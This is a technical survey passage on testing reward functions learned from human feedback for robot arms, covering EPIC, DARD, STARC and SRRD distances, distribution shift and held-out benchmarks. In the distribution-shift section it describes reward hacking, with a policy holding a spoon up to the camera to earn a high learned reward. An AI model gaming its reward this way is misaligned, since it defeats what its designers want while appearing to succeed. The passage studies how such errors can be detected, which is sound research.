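# Offline and online evaluation of reward functions learned from human feedback

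## What a learned reward function is and how it can be tested

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a reward function assigns a number to what happened, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase the total. In a game, the score can serve as the reward. For most other work, nobody can write down a suitable function, so engineers fit one (usually a neural network) to human demonstrations or judgements. This is called a learned reward function, or reward model.

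Researchers can test a learned reward function offline, by scoring it against data fixed in advance, or online, by training a machine with it and observing what the machine does. The two tests can give different results because a machine that optimises a learned reward reaches situations that the fixed data doesn't contain.

*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) sets five tasks for a Franka arm, a common laboratory robot, including stacking cups, taking the lid off a pot, and picking up a spoon and putting it on a plate. At each step of a task, the arm and the objects are in some state *s*, the arm takes an action *a* (such as a small movement or opening the gripper), and a new state *s′* follows. The policy π is the rule that picks actions from states, and a rollout is one recorded attempt by a policy. The ground-truth reward *R* is the one the designers want.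 For the spoon task, it could be 1 at the step where the spoon comes to rest on the plate and 0 at every other step.

The return of an attempt τ is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, write it as

$$g(\tau;R)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, success at step 100 gives a return of about 0.37 and success at step 200 about 0.13, so a quick success beats a slow one. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Regret is the expected return lost by following some other policy instead. If the best policy succeeds in 90% of attempts and another in 60%, then without discounting the second has a regret of 0.3. Regret always refers to the ground-truth reward, which is why outside simulation one can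 seldom compute it.

People learn reward functions because even the spoon task is hard to specify by hand. The arm's cameras deliver pixels, and "the spoon is on the plate" is not a simple function of pixels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and adds that a simple hand-written approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

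### Learning the reward from people

In learning from demonstrations, a person guides the arm through the task several times, and an algorithm looks for a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. Far too many functions meet this condition, a problem Ng and Russell called "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives an extreme example, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and therefore fits any demonstration.

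Suppose every demonstration shows a spoon being placed on a plate at the left edge of a table. A reward for "spoon on the plate" fits the data, and so does a reward for "spoon at the left edge". If the plate is then moved to the right, a policy trained on the second reward will still put the spoon at the left edge, where there is no plate. Some differences between rewards, such as doubling every value, never change the optimal policy. But Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that others change it only in states that no demonstration contained.

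*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that ambiguity about the reward function can remain even with infinite data of the same kind. According to the paper, this ambiguity is harmless when every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same outcome in the application at hand, as in the spoon example if the plate stays in the same place.

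When several rewards fit the same demonstrations, algorithms rely on assumptions to deal with the ambiguity. Ng and Russell favour the reward that most sharply separates the demonstrated policy from worse ones. The maximum causal entropy method, which Gleave and Toyer explain, assumes the demonstrator seeks return but acts partly at random, so it treats an occasional slip as noise. Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over all compatible rewards, but they are hard to scale. None of these methods adds evidence about cases missing from the demonstrations, such as a plate on the right.

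Preferences are a different kind of data. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, an older statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred})=\frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}}$$

Here R̂₁ and R̂₂ are the predicted rewards summed over the steps of each clip. Suppose the gripper closes on the spoon in clip 1, for a total of 2, and waves about beside it in clip 2, for a total of 1. The probability that a person picks clip 1 is then e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73. Elo chess ratings similarly convert a difference in points into a chance of winning. Training adjusts the network to make people's answers as probable as possible. The penalty for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it: 0.31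 if the person picks clip 1, and 1.31 if the person picks clip 2. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. This assumption changes 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so the ambiguity returns in another form. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in tasks of variable length, two rewards that differ by a constant can predict identical preferences yet have different optimal policies. Suppose success is worth 10 and ends the attempt, and an attempt without success runs for 500 steps. Adding 1 to the reward of every step doesn't change the predicted preference between any two clips of equal length. But without discounting, succeeding at step 100 now earns 110, while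 running all 500 steps without success earns 500.

Engineers also fit the reward model for one purpose, predicting comparisons, and then use it for another, training a policy, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes. A model that predicts comparisons well may still be poor for training a policy.

Progress labels are common in robotics. The simplest robot reward is what *RoboReward* (2026) calls binary success, which is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, object that this reward cannot distinguish an action that advances the task from one that does nothing or undoes earlier work. A progress reward instead scores how much of the task is complete. The labels can come from people who assign scores or mark where each stage ends (software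 fills in the values between the marks), or from elapsed time.

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which presents a reward model for many robots and tasks, uses elapsed time to label progress in expert demonstrations. Frame *t* of a recording with *T* frames gets the label *t*/*T*, so frame 20 of 80 gets 0.25. This assumes that work advances steadily, but Zhang and colleagues note that it often does not, because careful alignment can take a long time with little visible change. The rule does not work for failed attempts. If the arm in an 80-frame recording lifts the spoon at frame 20, drops it at frame 40 and knocks it off the table at frame 60, the rule still labels frame 60 as 0.75. Liang and colleagues therefore leave most failures without a progress label and train on comparisons between whole successful and failed attempts. They also run parts of good recordings backwards,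 with falling labels, to imitate a robot undoing its own work.

### What "offline" and "online" refer to

Researchers use these two words for three separate choices, and it is easy to run them together.

One choice is when to gather the human feedback. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls learning from human feedback offline when the only available preferences were collected beforehand, and online when more can be collected adaptively. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives a sharper criterion, which is that in offline learning the fitted model has no influence on the data. The main method of Christiano and colleagues is online in this sense. People judge clips of the policy's behaviour, their judgments update the reward model, and the updated model is used to train the policy, with all of these processes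 running at once.

Another choice is whether to train the policy online or offline. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call training online when the policy keeps collecting new experience, and offline when it learns from a static dataset and acts in the world only after training has ended. This distinction does not depend on human labels. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), which concerns language models, calls preference learning online when it uses samples from the current policy, and offline when it uses samples from a fixed reference model. By that definition, a method can be online even if people gave all their judgements in advance.

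A learned reward function can be tested offline or online. *Physical AI* (2026) defines offline evaluation for robots in general as using demonstrations, logged episodes or held-out trajectories "without new robot interaction". Testing a reward model online requires training a policy with it.

| Choice | Offline | Online | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people give feedback | All of it before policy training | Throughout policy training | Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training and, as a contrast, only at its start |
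| How the policy trains | On a static dataset | On experience it keeps collecting | Liang and colleagues used one reward model for both kinds of training |
| How researchers test the reward | Against fixed, labelled data | By the behaviour of a policy that learns from it | Thiruvenkadam and colleagues scored reward models on 250 labelled rollouts and also trained a real arm with some of them |

The choices can be combined freely. In the arrangement that *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as typical, a reward model learns offline from stored preferences and then supplies the reward in an online phase. A reward model that no longer changes while the policy learns is called frozen. Similarly, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues collected their examples of failure first, then trained the policy online on the robot, and tested the rewards both offline and online. Calling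 such a reward model "offline" would not make clear which choice is meant. Offline and online *evaluation* concern only the last row of the table.

### Testing a reward by training on it

The usual online test is the rollout method, in which researchers train a policy on the learned reward and then examine its rollouts. When the ground-truth reward is available, as in simulation, they compute the policy's return under it. Otherwise, people watch the robot and judge its behaviour. The method is appealing because the reward is meant to produce good behaviour. However, it takes considerable resources, and Kaufmann and colleagues observe that researchers often cannot use it at all in medicine or autonomous driving.

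Gleave and colleagues describe two errors that can arise from testing a reward function by training a policy on it, even when the training is feasible. The first, a false negative, occurs when the reward matches what the user wants but looks bad because the learning algorithm fails to optimise it. For example, if the arm never happens to lift the spoon during its allotted training time, even a perfect reward for placing the spoon will produce a useless policy. Zhang and colleagues list other influences on the result that are unrelated to the reward's accuracy, including the design of the policy network and how the experimenters reset the scene between attempts.

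A false positive is a bad reward function that looks good because the test environment never exposed its errors. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, an agent can reach three states, which the user ranks A over B over C but the learned reward ranks A over C over B. Suppose A is a spoon on the plate, B the spoon on the table and C the spoon on the floor. The user values these states at 3, 2 and 1, while the learned reward assigns them 3, 1 and 2. As long as the plate is there, a well-trained policy puts the spoon on it and has zero regret. More rollouts of that policy won't reveal the mistake, because none of them ends in B or C. If the plate is removed, a policy well trained on the same reward puts the spoon on the floor, which the user values at 1, instead of leaving it on the table, which the user values at 2, so regret rises from 0 to 1.

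An offline test could have caught this with little effort. The learned reward gets two of the three possible comparisons right (A with B and A with C) and B with C wrong, for an accuracy of two thirds. But the test reveals the error only if the test set includes a comparison of B with C. If every recorded pair compares a success with a failure, the same faulty reward scores 100%. Gleave and colleagues propose measuring the distance between two reward functions directly, without training a policy, but this also requires choosing the situations on which to compare them.

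### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the fixed data and those the policy encounters once it starts learning, including how often each occurs. Levine and colleagues say it happens because a new policy visits different states and, more subtly, because maximising the expected return produces a shift of its own.

A small calculation shows how this second cause affects a reward model. Suppose the arm has a hundred possible behaviours. The model scores ninety-nine of them exactly right, and the best of those has a ground-truth reward of 0.8. The hundredth is holding the spoon up to the camera so that it seems to lie on the plate. Its ground-truth reward is 0.1, but the model scores it at 0.95. The average error over all the behaviours is less than 0.01, and the model ranks at least 98% of pairs correctly, since at most 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs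 are in the wrong order. However, a policy that maximises the learned reward chooses the behaviour with the highest score, which is the one the model overrates, so its regret is 0.7. If the fixed data came from demonstrations, they would probably not include the camera trick, and the offline error would be zero. Reward misidentification is when a learned reward predicts held-out labels well but still produces bad behaviour when optimised. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the learned reward while lowering the ground-truth reward.

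People are another source of shift. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), which deals with robots that assist a person, finds that scoring a robot against a fixed record of human behaviour assumes that the robot never leaves the recorded states and that the person's goals don't change. Both assumptions fail once the robot acts, because the person and the robot adapt to each other.

Small errors also compound over the length of a task. Levine and colleagues consider a policy that learns by copying correct actions and errs with probability ε on the recorded states. Over *H* steps, the best possible guarantee on its number of mistakes grows with *H*²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where its error rate has no limit. If the policy can also get correct answers for the states it reaches itself, the guarantee grows only with *H*ε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, *H*²ε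 is 100, which allows a mistake at every step, and *H*ε is 1. The result concerns copied actions, not rewards, but a frozen reward model has a similar problem, because its accuracy on recorded states doesn't guarantee accuracy on the unfamiliar states a policy may reach.

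## Distances between reward functions computed from fixed data

The most direct offline test of a learned reward function compares its values with those of a reference reward, ideally the ground truth, on a set of recorded transitions (*s*, *a*, *s′*). The average difference between the two sets of values is a poor measure, because doubling every reward makes the difference large without changing the best policy. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani et al., 2023) describes the opposite error, in which two rewards are almost equal at every transition but rank all policies in opposite orders. Multiplying one reward by a tiny positive number and by the negative of that number produces such a pair.

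Potential shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged. It adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward of every transition, where Φ is any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Engineers often use a potential that rises as the spoon nears the plate, because a policy learns faster from frequent hints. Over a whole attempt, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the first state and the discounted potential of the last. The policy cannot influence the first state, and discounting shrinks the last term towards zero in a long attempt. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes the set of optimal policies, and that any other added term does change it for some reward and some environment. Gleave and colleagues therefore call two reward functions equivalent if shaping and multiplication by a positive number can turn one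 into the other.

Adding a constant to every reward also counts as shaping if the task never ends. If success ends the attempt, a constant can change the best policy, as with the arm that earns more by running for 500 steps than by succeeding. A measure that is unaffected by constants won't detect this error unless the data include steps after success, where the reward is 0.

### How EPIC works

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) is a distance that Gleave and colleagues designed to be zero for equivalent rewards. Its first stage rewrites each reward function in a canonical form, a standard version shared by all rewards that differ only by shaping:

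$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. The formula takes the reward of a transition, adds the discounted average reward for leaving *s′*, and subtracts the average reward for leaving *s* and a constant. If shaping raises the potential of *s′*, the reward for arriving there goes up and the average reward for leaving goes down, so the two changes cancel.

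The second stage measures how closely the two canonical rewards move together. It draws transitions from a coverage distribution, which specifies the situations to test and how often each occurs, and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two sets of values. The distance is

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 1 for exactly opposite ones and about 0.71 for unrelated ones. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward has no effect.

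In a two-state example small enough to work by hand, the spoon is on the table or on the plate, and at each step the arm can move it or leave it. The discount factor γ is 0.5. The true reward is 1 whenever a step ends with the spoon on the plate. A shaped version uses a potential of 2 for the plate and 0 for the table. A third, faulty reward is 1 only when the spoon moves from the table to the plate.

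| Transition | True | Shaped | Faulty | Canonical: true | Canonical: shaped | Canonical: faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table to table | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| Table to plate | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Plate to table | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| Plate to plate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

The shaped reward for moving the spoon from the plate to the table is −2. The average shaped reward is (0 + 2)/2 = 1 for leaving the table state, (−2 + 0)/2 = −1 for leaving the plate state, and 0 overall. The canonical value is −2 + 0.5 × 1 − (−1) − 0 = −0.5, the same as for the true reward.

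Without the canonical form, the Pearson distance from the true reward is 0.38 for the shaped version and 0.46 for the faulty one, so the harmless change looks nearly as bad as the harmful one. Using the canonical form changes these distances to 0 and 0.53. The faulty reward is harmful because a policy that maximises it keeps lifting the spoon off the plate in order to put it back, and its true return starting from the table is 1.33 instead of 2.

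If the recordings all stop when the spoon reaches the plate, the coverage distribution contains only the first two rows, on which the true and faulty rewards are perfectly correlated. The EPIC distance of the faulty reward then falls from 0.53 to 0, even with the averages computed as before.

### The regret bound and its constant

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. Let π\* be the optimal policy for the true reward *R*, let π̂ be the optimal policy for the learned reward R̂, and let *G* be the expected return under *R*. With finitely many states and actions,

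$$G(\pi^*)-G(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R,\hat R),$$

where ‖*R*‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. The constant *K* links the bound to the data. It must be large enough that, for every transition and every time step, *K* times the transition's probability under the coverage distribution is at least its probability under either optimal policy. If the policy trained on R̂ makes some transition half the time at a given step, and that transition makes up one in a thousand of the test data, *K* is at least 500. If the data lack the transition altogether, no *K* is large enough and the bound says nothing. This is the situation of the recordings that stop at the plate.

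A uniform coverage distribution guarantees that *K* is finite and at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for 100 states and 4 actions. Leaving out transitions that will never happen makes *K* smaller and the bound tighter, but nobody knows for certain which transitions to leave out before training the policy.

The bound is loose even when *K* is small. In the spoon example with uniform coverage, *K* is 4, and the bound for the faulty reward is about 67 times the size of the true reward. The actual regret is 0.67, and no policy could lose more than 2. The result is more useful for showing that regret approaches zero as the distance does, in any environment whose transitions the data cover. It concerns optimal policies, which real training may not find. A large distance doesn't guarantee large regret. Gleave and colleagues describe an environment that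 jumps to a random state whatever the agent does, so every policy earns the same and regret is always zero.

Because EPIC does not depend on how the environment behaves, it can assign different rewards a nonzero distance even when they lead to the same behavior in a particular environment. In a small grid with a "cliff" that carries a penalty, two of the hand-written rewards lead to the same route if the agent always moves where it intends, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the floor is slippery, one of them makes a detour along the far edge worthwhile and the other does not. Training a policy only in the non-slippery grid would have suggested that the rewards were equivalent.

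### What happened in PointMaze

A simpler alternative is episode return correlation, which adds up each reward over whole recorded attempts and correlates the totals. It needs no canonical form, and it works if every attempt begins in the same state. When starting states vary, shaping adds a different amount to each total. On a task where an agent moves along a line towards a target, Gleave and colleagues found a return-correlation distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, against less than 0.001 for EPIC. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons on this task in 17 seconds, while training policies on the rewards would have taken over four hours.

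Their main test used PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point must travel around a wall to a goal. They learned four rewards from synthetic data generated with the ground-truth reward, without human labels. One was learned by regression on the true reward values and another from preferences between short clips. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward to distinguish expert demonstrations from a policy's behaviour while the policy trains on that reward. One of these two depends only on states, and the other on states and actions.

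For each reward, they computed the distance from the ground truth with three coverage distributions: rollouts of a policy that acts at random, of an expert, and of a mixture that switches between the two with a probability of 5% at each step. They then trained new policies from scratch on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Distances in the table are multiplied by 1,000, and returns closer to zero are better.

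| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
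| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, the distances separate good from bad under all three distributions and predict the outcome in a maze not used to compute them. They are less informative about small differences. The preference reward is two to three times as far from the ground-truth reward as the regression reward is, yet their returns in the original maze are nearly equal. In the changed maze, policies trained on the preference reward did better than those trained on the ground-truth reward, which shows that returns can depend heavily on the training process. Because the four rewards fall into two well-separated groups, they can't establish that the distance correctly ranks rewards of similar quality.

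Policies trained alongside the adversarial rewards, while those rewards were still changing, reached returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as the ground truth. New policies trained on the frozen rewards failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the original policies made but not on those made by a policy starting from scratch.

### The Mirage reward

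Gleave and colleagues built Mirage, the reward in the table's last row, by hand to make their own method fail. Mirage equals the ground truth everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the real goal. A policy that optimises Mirage goes to that spot and gets a return of −30.4, among the worst in the experiment.

On expert data, Mirage's distance from the ground truth is 0.05, because the expert goes straight to the goal and has no reason to approach the false one. The ground truth's distance from itself is also 0.05, rather than exactly zero, because the method relies on samples. On random data, Mirage's distance is 17.0, about half that of the regression reward, because random movement rarely gets around the wall. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.5 to 35.2, as one would expect when the result depends on a few rare visits. An engineer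 using either data set to choose among the rewards would have picked Mirage over all four learned ones.

On the mixture, the distance jumps to 397, close to that of the states-only adversarial reward. The expert's actions take the agent past the wall, and the random ones make it stray from the path into the area where Mirage is wrong. For robot data, successful demonstrations alone are too narrow, and so is random motion that never gets beyond the first stage of a task. Attempts that start competently and then go off course cover many more of the states a policy might reach. But the mixture worked here because the false goal happened to lie in the area it covered, and when nobody knows where an error is, nothing guarantees that a mixture will cover it.

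Poor coverage can also make a good reward look bad. When Gleave and colleagues confined the agent to a tiny square that excluded the goal, the regression reward's distance rose to 705, close to the states-only adversarial reward's 713. Mirage had a distance of 0.03.

### The problem of impossible transitions

To compute the canonical form, EPIC pairs each state with other states drawn at random, so most of the pairs are jumps that no robot could make in one step. Gleave and colleagues did this deliberately, since a transition that is impossible in training may be possible elsewhere. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that this makes little sense for learned rewards. A hand-written formula gives a meaningful value even for a home robot that teleports across the room, but a neural network trained on real movement gives an arbitrary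 one, because its training data contained nothing similar.

Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), keeps the correlation stage and changes the averages:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here *S′* is a state that can follow *s*, and *S″* is one that can follow *s′*, according to a model of the environment, which can be a simulator or a network trained on recorded steps. The last average still pairs states that may not follow one another, but they lie close together, so the reward network's inputs are not far from its training data. Shaping cancels as it does in EPIC.

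Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm that must bring its tip to a target. The learned rewards again came from synthetic labels.

| Reward | EPIC, random data | EPIC, expert data | DARD, random data | DARD, expert data | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Regression | 182 | 175 | 49.7 | 184 | 82.3 |
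| Preferences | 165 | 170 | 63.5 | 251 | 32.8 |

EPIC placed the preference reward closer to the true reward than it placed the regression reward, although policies trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much. DARD ranked the two correctly with both kinds of data. On expert data, the gap between the EPIC distances is smaller than the standard error of either, so EPIC's failure there is better described as an inability to separate the two rewards. On random data, the DARD distances differ by only about 14 points, which would not have been enough to predict the drop in return from 82 to 33.

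Two further results from Wulfe and colleagues support the explanation that impossible transitions distort EPIC distances. They trained another regression reward on shuffled data, which contains the same kind of impossible transitions that EPIC uses. Its EPIC distance on random data was 27.3, compared with 182 for the first regression reward, while the return barely changed (80.4). They also wrote a reward that equals a shaped ground truth on possible transitions and is noise on impossible ones. Policies trained on it did as well as those trained on the ground truth, and its DARD distance was 0, but its EPIC distance was 529.

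DARD compares each transition with its near neighbours, so noise in the learned network dominates when they all have almost the same reward. Wulfe and colleagues found this in PointMaze, where a regression reward had a DARD distance of 195 on random data and an EPIC distance of 14.8. Making each time step five times longer reduced the DARD distance to 16.3. This matters for real robot arms, which typically move so little between decisions that a smooth progress reward hardly changes.

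The model of the environment can also be wrong. Collisions are rare in driving data, so a model trained on such data might never predict one. Two rewards that disagree only about collisions could then appear equivalent, unless the test data contain some. And if the environment changes after the test, a distance based on its old behaviour may no longer apply. EPIC avoids relying on the environment's dynamics, but as a result it also compares rewards on impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting.

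### Why EPIC is not "sound"

Skalse and colleagues ask what a distance between rewards should guarantee in the first place. Their answer is that a small distance should mean a small loss relative to what is at stake. Write *J*₁ and *J*₂ for the expected returns under two rewards. A distance *d* is sound if there is a constant *U* such that, whenever the second reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

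$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2).$$

The left side is the return under *R*₁ lost by moving from π₁ to π₂ because π₂ scores better under *R*₂. The bracket is the difference in return between the best and worst possible policies. The bound covers any improvement under *R*₂, whereas EPIC's original bound covers only fully optimal policies.

EPIC fails the test, as does every distance that removes only shaping and scale. The STARC paper proves this by taking a reward and its exact opposite, so that the best policy for one is the worst for the other, then scaling both down and adding the same large term to each. This term has no effect on any policy's expected return, but it dominates after normalisation, so the two rewards become almost identical.

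For example, suppose a lamp in the robot's room turns red or green at random at every step. The first reward is 1 for red and −1 for green, plus 0.01 if the spoon is on the plate. The second is the same, except that it subtracts 0.01 if the spoon is on the plate. The lamp adds nothing to any policy's expected return, since the robot can't affect it. The best policy for the second reward therefore keeps the spoon off the plate, which is the worst behaviour under the first. Yet if the spoon is on the plate in half of the test data, the EPIC distance between the two rewards is only 0.005.

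This is consistent with the earlier regret bound, which scales with the overall size of the reward, because the lamp makes the reward large. A loss of 0.01 per step is small next to values of 1 and −1, but it is all the reward the robot could have influenced. Skalse and colleagues argue, convincingly for this purpose, that a user needs to compare the loss with what the robot could have influenced.

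Their own family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), removes the lamp's contribution as well. The technical name for this kind of change is *S′*-redistribution: it moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. One canonical form that deals with it is

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big],$$

where *S′* now ranges over the states that can actually follow *s* and *a*, and *V*^π(*s*) is the expected return from state *s* under some fixed policy π, which may simply act at random. Averaging over outcomes sets the lamp's share to zero. The method then divides each canonical reward by its size and measures how far apart the results are. In the lamp example they are exact opposites.

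Skalse and colleagues prove that all STARC distances are sound. They also prove completeness, meaning that when the distance is large, using the wrong reward to choose between some pair of policies loses a lot of true reward. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC distances up to constant factors. EPIC is not complete. DARD is not complete in some environments because rewards on impossible transitions can still affect it.

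In randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the closest STARC counterpart, a smaller improvement than one might expect from the theory. Details that are interchangeable in the theory also affected the results. A different way of measuring size and distance raised the STARC correlation to 0.873, and one such choice lowered the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052.

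The guarantees apply to finite environments and exactly computed distances. In the continuous Reacher task, the STARC distance estimated from samples was about 0.9 between the ground truth and a shaped copy of it, where the correct distance is 0. The estimated distance from the ground truth was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated ground truth. This order is correct, but because the estimate was 0.9 for two equivalent rewards, it can't be used to certify that a learned reward is safe to optimise.

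### When most transitions are missing

All of these averages need data, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) examines what happens when data is scarce. A 10-by-10 grid has 100 states and so 10,000 ordered pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can produce fewer than 400 of those pairs. If rewards are available only for recorded transitions, most of the terms in EPIC's averages are missing, and the shaping no longer cancels.

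They demonstrate this with eight states and random shaping, where the canonical value of a particular transition should be the same every time. It was the same across 1,000 simulations with full data. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing, although the unshaped reward was only 1.

Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) builds its averages from states that do follow one another in the data. With *m*(*X*, *Y*) for the average reward of moving from the states in *X* to those in *Y*, the canonical form is

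$$\begin{aligned}C(R)(s,a,s')=\;&R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m(s',S_1)-m(s,S_2)-\gamma\,m(S_3,S_4)\\&+\gamma^2\big[m(S_1,S_5)-m(S_4,S_5)\big]+\gamma\big[m(S_3,S_6)-m(S_2,S_6)\big].\end{aligned}$$

The states in *S*₁ follow *s′*, and those in *S*₂ follow *s*. *S*₃ contains all the starting states in the data and *S*₄ their successors, while the states in *S*₅ and *S*₆ follow those in *S*₁ and *S*₂, respectively. The first line alone would not remove all the shaping, because the four groups of states have different average potentials. The second line cancels what remains. Only two of the averages, *m*(*S*₄, *S*₅) and *m*(*S*₃, *S*₆), pair states where the second may not follow the first, but both include some recorded transitions.

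Nyanhongo and colleagues show that if almost no ordinary forward transitions are missing, the worst-case leftover shaping, relative to the size of the canonical reward, is one third as large for SRRD as for EPIC and half as large as for DARD. In simulations on a 20-by-20 grid and a task with moving obstacles, they sampled transitions from two equivalent rewards, so the correct distance was 0. SRRD approached 0 with less data than the others. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation with no canonical form.

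That experiment shows only that SRRD recognises rewards that are the same, and a useless measure that always returned 0 would pass it. A second experiment required telling rewards apart, because it used the distances to identify which agent had produced a set of recorded attempts. On Robomimic, a collection of simulated and human demonstrations of robot manipulation, with task-completion rewards, SRRD's accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 80.3% for EPIC and 79.5% for DARD. Across all tasks and kinds of reward, SRRD was significantly better than EPIC in 22 of 28 cases. Nyanhongo and colleagues did not train policies on the rewards in either experiment to check whether a smaller distance meant a higher return. They also criticise STARC because estimating *V*^π in a large environment can take about as much work as training a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid.

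### The need for a reference reward

Every distance in this section requires a second reward function for comparison. In all the tests against trained policies, it came from the simulator. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that comparison with a ground truth is rarely possible outside benchmarks, and they propose training a stand-in on a large set of human data. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within a distance ε of the true reward, any other reward's distance from the truth is at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε. But finding ε requires at least a limited number of queries to the true reward, and for a household robot only people can be queried.

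Wulfe and colleagues suggest a version that takes less work: experts assign reward values to a small number of demonstrations, and a network trained on these labels serves as the reference. They also suggest comparing each retrained reward with an earlier version that has worked well in use, and inspecting the cases where the two differ. Both checks are practical, but any mistakes in the reference carry over to the result. If the old and new rewards both overrate a spoon held up to the camera, the distance between them is small despite the error.

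Gleave and colleagues also suggest grouping reward models made with different methods or data and trusting the larger groups more. This works only to the extent that the models' errors are independent, and models trained on the same people's judgements of the same videos may well make the same errors.

Human feedback such as preferences and success labels also doesn't assign values to individual transitions. Deriving a reference reward from it therefore requires fitting another reward model, which may itself be inaccurate.

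## Held-out benchmarks and estimates from logged data

A held-out benchmark is a set of labeled recordings that the reward model was not trained on. The labels record whether an attempt succeeded, how far it got, or which of two attempts was better. Researchers run the model on the recordings and measure how well its scores match the labels, which requires no reference reward.

The result depends heavily on the measure. Suppose the arm attempts the spoon task five times. In attempt A it places the spoon on the plate, in B it leaves the spoon hanging over the rim, in C it drops the spoon beside the plate, in D it only nudges the spoon, and in E it never touches it. A person labels them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

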